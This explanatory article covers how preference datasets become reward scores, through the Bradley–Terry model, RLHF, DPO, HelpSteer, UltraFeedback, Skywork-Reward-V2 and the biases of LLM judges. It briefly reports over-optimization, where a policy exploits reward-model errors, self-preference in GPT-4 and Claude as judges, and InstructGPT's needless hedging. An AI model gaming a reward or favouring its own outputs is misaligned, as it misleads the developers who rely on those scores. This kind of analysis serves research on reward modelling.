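# Preference datasets as reward signals for evaluating AI responses and choosing prompts

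## How comparisons between answers become a reward score

Each entry in a preference dataset contains two responses to the same request and records which one a person judged better. Companies that build language models collect many of these judgements and fit a statistical formula to them that gives each response a score. Developers use this score as a reward signal, a number that stands in for how good a response is. They can then judge single responses, rank models, train a model to answer differently, or choose between two wordings of an instruction.

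In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores, which is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Machine-learning researchers used human comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to improve text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant at OpenAI and a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A team collects comparisons, trains a scoring model on them, and then adjusts the language model until its responses score higher.

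### The preference pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives an example from February 2025, when two chatbots received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem gave the fish an ocean in its heart. The other played on the three-second memory that people attribute to goldfish, so that every lap of the bowl felt new. No answer key exists for a request like this, but a rater (a person who compares or scores responses) can still say which poem is better. That judgment creates a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (any text given to a language model), two responses to it, and a label that records which response the rater preferred.

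Raters are asked to compare answers rather than grade them mostly because grades are hard to give consistently. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two with confidence. Raters also don't have to agree on what a 7 means. Comparing answers is also easier than writing a model answer. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8*, from a course built on the textbook, that both people and models can tell a better response from a worse one long before they can produce the better one.

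A label that records only which answer won leaves out how much better it was. Some teams also ask raters how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the team reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 and, as Lambert reports, dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

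A language model can also compare answers. Such a model, called an LLM judge, receives grading instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a verdict or a grade. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate other models and, because human labelers are expensive, to label preference pairs in bulk.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is a model trained to give a response a score that predicts which responses raters will prefer. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a response together. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the labels. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

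P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

To train the reward model, a developer needs a measure of how badly its scores fit the labels. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose:

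loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Minimizing the average of this quantity over all pairs means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

Suppose the reward model gives one goldfish poem 2.0 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first poem 82% of the time. If the rater does choose it, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the rater chooses the second poem, which the model gave a probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70. The size of the correction to each score equals the probability the model gave the rejected poem, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A surprising label therefore moves the scores about four and a half times as much as an expected one, which helps the model learn from its mistakes but also means that a careless label can do disproportionate damage.

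### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to both scores raises the poems to 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the gap at 1.5, the predicted probability at 0.82 and the loss at 0.20. Zhao proves the general case in one line. Every score r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, is replaced by r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

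The constant can be different for every prompt, so the comparisons do not determine how scores compare between prompts. If a goldfish poem scores 2.0 and an explanation of a tax rule scores 3.0, no label in the dataset supports the conclusion that the explanation is better. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, makes the same point about whole domains. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their comparisons give no basis for comparing scores across the two. A reward model will still score both the poem and the tax explanation, because one network scores everything, but no rater has checked the difference between their scores, which comes from how the network generalizes.

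Shifting the rewards doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of InstructGPT's rewards by the same amount to make the responses their raters had written by hand average zero. This makes the scores easier to work with but leaves the differences between prompts as uncertain as before. A raw score also doesn't give the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step for anyone who needs that probability, for instance to decide when a system should hand a question to a stronger model. These limits don't matter when a developer compares responses to one prompt, but they do when a developer ranks prompts by score to select training data.

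### What the formula assumes

The reward model places every response to a prompt on one scale, so a single number has to combine accuracy, tone, length, safety and taste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a response that is safe but unhelpful. Its score depends on how much weight the model gives to safety relative to helpfulness, whether or not anyone chose that weighting. When raters want different things, the score also averages their preferences.

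The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent in strength as well as order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1.0, so the gap between A and C must be 2.0 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Any other figure contradicts the formula, and raters who prefer C to A contradict it badly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that one set of scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if the log-odds, which the formula equates with the score gaps, add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When they do not, training still produces scores, but these are a compromise and can reverse the ranking the rater would have reached after careful thought.

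Passing this test is only limited evidence that preferences track quality. The same paper shows that a rater's consistent habit, such as favoring concise responses or familiar formats, satisfies the condition perfectly. A reward model can fit that habit without error and still rank the worse response higher whenever the habit outweighs the quality difference the rater noticed.

Finally, the noise in the model depends only on the score gap. With a gap of 1.5, raters should prefer the lower-scored response 18% of the time, whether the responses are two-line poems or two-page proofs and whether the rater is fresh or on the hundredth pair of the day. This is implausible for human raters, whose labels will probably be closer to random for a long proof with a hidden error than for a short answer with a visible one. The basic model also doesn't allow ties, so a rater who sees no difference must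 still pick one response. Lambert adds that preferences drift while people label and change with how the interface frames the choice.

The formula can still be useful despite these failures. Zhao treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process, and Lambert calls it an approximation that often works well. But a good fit to the training pairs is weak evidence that a reward model is reliable, so developers also test it on pairs it has not seen.

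### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward score is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses to one prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The language model does not change, so every request requires the extra computation. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Because all n responses share a prompt, the free constant is the same for each and does not affect the choice. A developer can also train the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Successful projects have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt for this method.

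Reinforcement learning trains the language model that the developer wants to improve, called the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors, and pushing the score too far can stop true quality from rising or make it fall (over-optimization). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model and maximize r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If β = 0.1 and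 a response scores 2.0 but has become 150 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 150, or about 0.5, which leaves 1.5. Zhao proves that the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the two goldfish poems began equally likely, the gap of 1.5 between their scores would make the better-scoring poem about 4.5 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 20 times as likely at β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because the rescaling cancels it.

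Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the result just described to express the scores in terms of the best policy, so r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, as c(x) did. A developer can then compute the loss from the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities, without a scoring model or sampling new responses. If training has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's, the difference in log-ratios is 1.39. At β = 0.1 that implies a predicted preference of only 0.53, so the loss still pushes strongly to widen the gap. The pairs often contain responses from older or different models, so the policy gets no feedback on what it would write now. Lambert observes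 that, because the loss depends only on the difference in log-ratios, training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further, and it is not clear which responses gain the lost probability.

### Three meanings of "choosing a prompt"

Preference scores can help choose prompts as well as responses, but "prompt" can mean three things. An instruction prompt, such as the standing directions a company gives its customer-service chatbot, is placed before many inputs. A training prompt is a query that a model answers during training so that a reward model or a judge can score the response. A test prompt is a benchmark query used to compare models.

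To give the older model GPT-3 a fair chance, two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour writing instruction prompts for it. These were prefixes meant to make it follow instructions, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. For the reinforcement-learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 training prompts from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. They took their test prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of training.

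The criteria for choosing a prompt depend on its use. An instruction prompt is good if it improves responses across many inputs, so high scores count in its favor. High scores on a training prompt may only mean that the policy has nothing left to learn from it, and a test prompt on which every model scores well cannot distinguish between them. The free constant cancels when two instruction prompts are compared on the same inputs, provided the reward model receives only the input and the response. If it also receives the instruction, it is scoring responses to two different prompts, and the constant no longer cancels.

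### What a label stands for

Suppose a student asks a tutoring chatbot to solve an equation. One response works through it in a friendly tone, while the other gives a hint and asks the student to try the next step. A rater prefers the first. The label has the same form whatever the rater's reason, but it could mean at least four things.

The rater could have chosen a response because they liked it, including its tone, length and layout. Whether it was helpful depends on the person who asked, who is often someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written most of the prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted from the text alone. In this example, the student may have wanted the answer for a deadline or may have wanted to learn.

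A preference label records that one response beat another, but both may be wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often just the clearer or less incorrect one. In some datasets, the label does indicate correctness. In mathematics, for example, a developer can automatically build pairs with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

Intended behavior is what the developer wants the system to do. If the company built the tutor to give hints, the rater chose the wrong response, however friendly and accurate it was. Developers try to align labels with their intentions by giving raters written instructions, but what a label means can change within a project if the instructions do. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, then asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final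 evaluation, so the same two responses to a risky request could receive opposite labels at different stages. OpenAI has since published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders cannot check how closely the training data or the resulting behavior follow such a document.

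## InstructGPT and HelpSteer: reward models trained on paid raters' judgements

The meaning of a preference label depends on whom a developer hires and what it asks them to reward. The projects that led to ChatGPT documented both in some detail, so readers can trace how a few dozen contractors' choices became the reward for a commercial model. Later datasets keep much of the design of these projects and mainly change how much each rater records.

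### From video clips to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to a reward function. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which a clip's score is the sum of the rewards predicted at each moment.

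Bradley–Terry implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows, but people sometimes choose wrongly even on an easy pair. The team therefore made one change to the formula. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. A wrong label on an easy pair then adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, whereas under the plain formula the loss keeps growing with the gap.

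In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. An earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were poor. To avoid this, the team trained raters by comparing their judgments with its own, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

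### How InstructGPT turned rankings into a reward

Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed. They trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Customers had sent about 26,600 through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and raters wrote the other 6,600. The team needed the raters' prompts to get started because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The team also removed near-duplicates and capped each customer at about 200 prompts so that no single customer dominated the data.

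For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking K responses gives a preference for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The team dropped ties. Ranking yields many pairs for little work, but the pairs are not independent, since a rater who misreads one of nine responses can get all eight pairs that include it wrong. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it fit the training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update solved the problem and saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

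The raters were about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with the team's own rankings. Even in the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, raters could prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

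Such instructions can have side effects. The team told raters to reward epistemic humility and suspects this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The reward model had six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the team used it to train policies of every size. The team also used its scores to choose which version of the imitation-trained model to start from, because the scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of fit did. In each of about 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, the policy answered a random customer prompt and received the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. Training on the reward alone lowered results on some public language tests, so the team mixed in more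 of GPT-3's original training text, which reversed most of the decline.

In the main comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. Many of these raters had supplied the training labels, which might have biased the result, but a second group who had labeled no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the prompt contained all the facts needed, such as summarizing an article, raters also found invented information less often in InstructGPT's responses (21%) than in GPT-3's (41%).

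### The limit that disagreement sets

The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test how well the reward model predicted the choices of raters it hadn't learned from, the team divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model matched 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters it was trained on. The small drop suggests that it mostly learned preferences the raters shared, though they all worked under the same instructions.

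An accuracy of 72% is better than it sounds, because raters disagree too often for any model to reach 100%. Suppose that on every pair a share p of raters would choose the more popular response. Two raters agree when both choose it or both reject it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.726 gives p = 0.84. The best possible model, which always scores the more popular response higher, would then match a single rater's label 84% of the time.

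The limit can also be lower. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could match more than 73% of their labels. As long as raters choose independently, every other mixture gives a limit between these two. InstructGPT's reward model therefore predicted one rater's choice about as well as a second rater would have, and its room for improvement could have been anywhere from zero to eleven percentage points.

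Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for summaries, much of the disagreement is individual error that more labels would average out, which puts the limit nearer the top of the range. Their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not help if choices on the disputed pairs were random. If all pairs were equally hard and the researchers chose as the raters did, voting would raise agreement to about 78%, close to the observed figure. The researchers also agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% otherwise, although discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes.

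All of this is about matching labels, which can themselves be wrong. High agreement between raters doesn't prove that they worked carefully. InstructGPT's second group of raters, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did.

### HelpSteer2: ratings, strengths and reasons

To save money, OpenAI's team had usually asked only one rater to label each InstructGPT comparison. The chip maker NVIDIA collected more information per pair for its HelpSteer datasets. Other researchers later used the first of these to test ways of choosing training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which three to five raters judged every pair. Each rater first scored both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then said which response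 was better, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

Separate scores can show that a response won despite being rated less correct, which a preference label alone would not reveal. The correctness score is still a rater's opinion and isn't checked against an answer key. The comparisons also added detail to the scores, because the combined preference favored one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

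Raters found it hard to agree on both which response was better and by how much. The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements most. The raw labels scored 0.49. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Removing the 22% that showed no preference on average raised it to 0.88 and left 7,118 pairs. Deleting disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the final figure describes only the data that was kept. It is also unclear whether filtering helps, since Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding doubtful labels generally made their reward model less accurate.

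### Bradley–Terry training against regression

Because HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, the NVIDIA team could test regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on matched data. A regression model learns to predict the rating, and its loss is the squared error. If raters gave a response 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. Bradley–Terry training leaves a free constant in the scores. The team's best Bradley–Terry model gave benchmark responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, a range with no fixed meaning. Regression removes the constant because each rating belongs to a single response, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed score, whatever its prompt. That threshold is less reliable if raters score inconsistently across prompts.

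The team also tried two ways of adding strength of preference, m, to the Bradley–Terry loss, where m is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better." The margin version subtracts m from the score gap before computing the loss, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by m. In the earlier example, the gap was 1.5 and the ordinary loss was 0.20. If raters called the winner much better, the scaled loss would be 0.60 and the margin loss would be 1.70, because subtracting 3 reduces the gap to −1.5.

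The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better response with a worse one. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

| What the model learned from | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
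| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Raters' written reasons | 88.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch were 0.3 points apart, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses the strength of preference. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, and further adjusting the model's weights raised the score to 94.1. A model trained to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by the same kind of model trained to name only the winner. The team had fewer than 7,000 training pairs with free-form explanations, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result.

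These are small differences on a weak test. Several of the same researchers argued in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, May 2025) that RewardBench was no longer useful for comparing the best reward models. They noted that top models scored above 95%, that GPT-4 had supplied some of the reference labels, and that in mathematics the better and worse responses marked their final answers in different formats. The head-to-head result is decent evidence that the methods are about equal, but it doesn't show which is better.

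### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 raters, which makes it more than four times as large as its predecessor. People with relevant degrees rated science questions, people who had worked as software engineers rated code, and fluent speakers rated prompts in other languages. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models.

Although the programmers were experts, their labels were not a reliable measure of correctness. The instructions asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their choices picked the correct program just 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that their raters judged code as a colleague would, while the benchmark tests only whether it gives the right result.

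Length caused a similar problem. A reward model trained on the English-language pairs preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was long. For a model trained on the multilingual pairs, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet a policy trained with the English reward model rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, while one trained with the multilingual model reached only 69.8. An LLM judge graded those responses, so a bias toward long answers shared by the judge and the English reward model may explain some of the difference.

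A companion dataset uses written feedback instead of comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that a low accuracy score is of little use if nobody can find the mistake in a response of several thousand words. Their raters wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was, and a separate group revised responses using those comments. The team trained one model to write such feedback and another to act on it, so that the raters' reasons could improve an answer directly without first being converted into a score.

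### Preference rewards beside automatic checks

Programs can check some answers without a rater, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Developers have increasingly trained on such checks, which work only where a correct answer exists. A program can't verify whether a story is engaging, and HelpSteer3-Preference uses this example to argue for continuing to collect human preferences. The paper also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data. This suggests that the companies found human labels worth paying for, though it doesn't show how much of their training depended on them.

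*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) is more specific about which rewards Apple used for which tasks. For general requests, with or without images, a reward model trained on preference data scored the responses, and Apple used this reward to improve helpfulness and instruction following. For mathematics and for science problems with images, a rule-based program checked the answers, and Apple used this reward to improve reasoning. These accounts date from 2025 and don't establish what mixture of rewards developers used for the models they released in 2026.

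Apple's graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of the preference data, much as OpenAI's raters had years earlier. They disagreed mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple responded by building a second reward model solely to estimate how consistent the preference labels, helpfulness ratings and predicted rewards for a prompt would be. It then chose training prompts by favoring the most consistent ones among groups with similar meanings. Training on these prompts instead of the previous set raised users' overall satisfaction in human evaluations by 1.3% to 2.0%, depending on the region, and a score on competition mathematics by 5%.

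## UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward-V2: preference labels written by models

Paid raters are slow and expensive, and a developer that changes what it wants to reward may have to hire them again. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for a way to avoid this while training a harmless assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, they wrote a short list of principles, had a language model judge which of two responses followed them better, and used its choices in place of human labels for harmfulness. They could change the objective by editing the list and running the labeling again. People still labeled helpfulness, but other teams soon used models for that too.

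### How UltraFeedback turned scores into pairs

Most researchers outside the large companies could not afford human raters. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset, for these researchers and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to do all the labeling. They took about 64,000 prompts from six public collections. ShareGPT, a set of people's conversations with ChatGPT, supplied 20,000. Two collections of model-written requests supplied 10,000 each, and most of the rest came from a library of standard language tasks. The team also included questions that invite a common misconception or contain a false premise, to test truthfulness.

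In UltraFeedback, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included strong and weak members of the same family. If every good response had come from one family, a reward model could have learned to recognize that family's style instead of quality.

GPT-4 then read the four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response expresses uncertainty when warranted) and helpfulness. The team gave GPT-4 a description of what each score meant and required a reason for each score it assigned. They averaged the four scores and, for any two responses to the same prompt, labeled the one with the higher average as chosen. If one response scores 5, 3, 4 and 4, and another scores 4, 5, 4 and 4, their averages are 4.0 and 4.25, so the second is chosen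 even though the first followed the instructions better. The team chose to weight the four aspects equally, and a different weighting would have reversed some labels.

The 64,000 prompts could have yielded about 384,000 pairs, at six per prompt. The dataset has 340,025, and tied averages probably explain most of the difference. When the team trained its own reward model, it used the size of each score difference as a margin, much as NVIDIA later did with its raters' strength of preference.

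### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. GPT-4 also matched the students' majority vote on 68.6% of pairs. By this measure, it could replace one student rater without making the labels noisier, but agreement doesn't show that the labels were correct. GPT-4 and the students disagreed on reasoning questions, and when an expert worked out the right answers, the expert's answers were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

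A better test is whether a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can predict human choices it has never seen. A model trained only on UltraFeedback averaged 66.8% accuracy across four datasets with human labels. Adding about 410,000 human preference pairs raised the average to 71.0%, but those pairs came from the same sources as three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human pairs and 65.2% with them. The human pairs therefore helped the model predict labels from the same sources, but gave almost no help with labels from a new one.

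Results from the trained policies are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 both labeled the data and judged the outcome. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a 13-billion-parameter model, that model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 76.5% to 91.5%. The team also compared GPT-4's verdicts with the students' on 266 pairs for a policy it had trained by reinforcement learning. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the students, partly because differences on individual test sets canceled out. On one of the three test sets, the policy's win rate was 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 46.3% according to the students, while on another the students' figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's.

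### How Skywork-Reward-V2 used a small human-checked set

By 2025 developers had many public preference pairs to train on, many of them labeled by models, but they had little idea which labels to trust. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) trained a reward model on nearly all the popular public datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single dataset. The team then gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to separate the good labels from the bad ones.

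Fewer than 20 people checked labels over about nine months. An LLM first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. The human raters corrected these notes and made the final decision. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run. They could consult LLMs but not simply copy their verdicts. The team reports 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human-checked pairs in total.

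The team used these pairs to guide LLM judges through eight rounds of labeling. In each round, it trained a reward model on the LLM-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For every checked pair, it searched the unverified pool for similar pairs and took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the team took eight similar pairs. Otherwise it took 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. LLM judges then labeled the new pairs, using up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team asked each LLM several times, took its most common answer, and combined the answers of several LLMs.

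No person checked the remaining 39 million or so pairs, each of which came with a label from its original source. The LLM judges, again using human-checked examples, decided only the pairs where the best reward model from the earlier rounds disagreed with that label. For every pair, a separate reward model that the team had trained only on human-checked pairs also had to agree with the original label. The team kept about 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

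The team then tried reversing the labels of the discarded pairs, making the rejected response the chosen one. To check this, it asked people to judge random samples. They agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When the team filtered with two older reward models instead, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones, which means four in ten reversals would have replaced a right label with a wrong one.

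### Results with and without the human checks

Liu and colleagues used an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, to compare several treatments of the same pairs. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLM judges and a reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 |
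| The same, with discarded pairs reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with discarded pairs reversed | 83.0 |

Unfiltered data barely helped the model, which started at 70.0 and still did not beat that score after training on another 12 million unfiltered pairs. Reversing the preference labels on the discarded pairs added four points when humans guided the filtering and almost nothing when they didn't, which makes sense if only the guided filter could reliably identify wrong labels.

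The guided data included the human-checked pairs themselves, so the table doesn't separate the value of those pairs from the value of showing them to LLM judges. A smaller experiment, covering one round, separates the two. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the judges similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Having people do the filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

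Human labels were not automatically better either. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Adding the LLM's notes on each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Most of the gain came from giving raters the means to check answers, which few raters in earlier projects had.

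The procedure reduces coverage because raters gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following a set guideline for each pair may leave out minority preferences. A filter that requires several models to agree probably removes more of these preferences.

### Order, length and self-preference

LLM judges have biases that do not average out with more labels. Developers also use these judges to rank models and compare instruction prompts, so the biases affect more than training data.

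Some judges favor whichever response comes first. Cui and colleagues found this bias in SteamSHP, an open model that compares two responses and picks the better one. On one set of human preferences, it was right 72.0% of the time when the preferred response came first and 38.8% when it came second, so it must have picked the first response about two-thirds of the time. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which left SteamSHP with an accuracy of 55.4%, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues randomized the order instead. This takes half as many judgments and stops the bias from favoring either response overall, but the bias can still make individual labels wrong.

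In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues measured how length affects an LLM judge that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. Telling the same model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. They then estimated statistically how much of each verdict came from the difference in length and subtracted it, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. A reward model can inherit this kind of preference from its training labels. Skywork's previous eight-billion-parameter model chose the correct response 74.2% of the time when both responses had the same style, but 49.3% when the wrong one was more polished. Skywork's new model of the same size did so 95.0% and 86.5% of the time.

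*Self-preference.* In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did. For an early version of Claude, the difference was about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause. GPT-4 was also among the 17 models whose responses it scored for UltraFeedback. The GPT models scored highest in every aspect. Their responses may have been the best, but the scores alone can't rule out favoritism.

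Developers usually respond by choosing a judge from a different family or by combining several judges, as Skywork did. That may not be enough if models from different families all favor model-written text, because the labels would then favor it too and training would reward it.

### Judging research proposals

Model labels are least reliable where experts need time and discussion to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The team kept only judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

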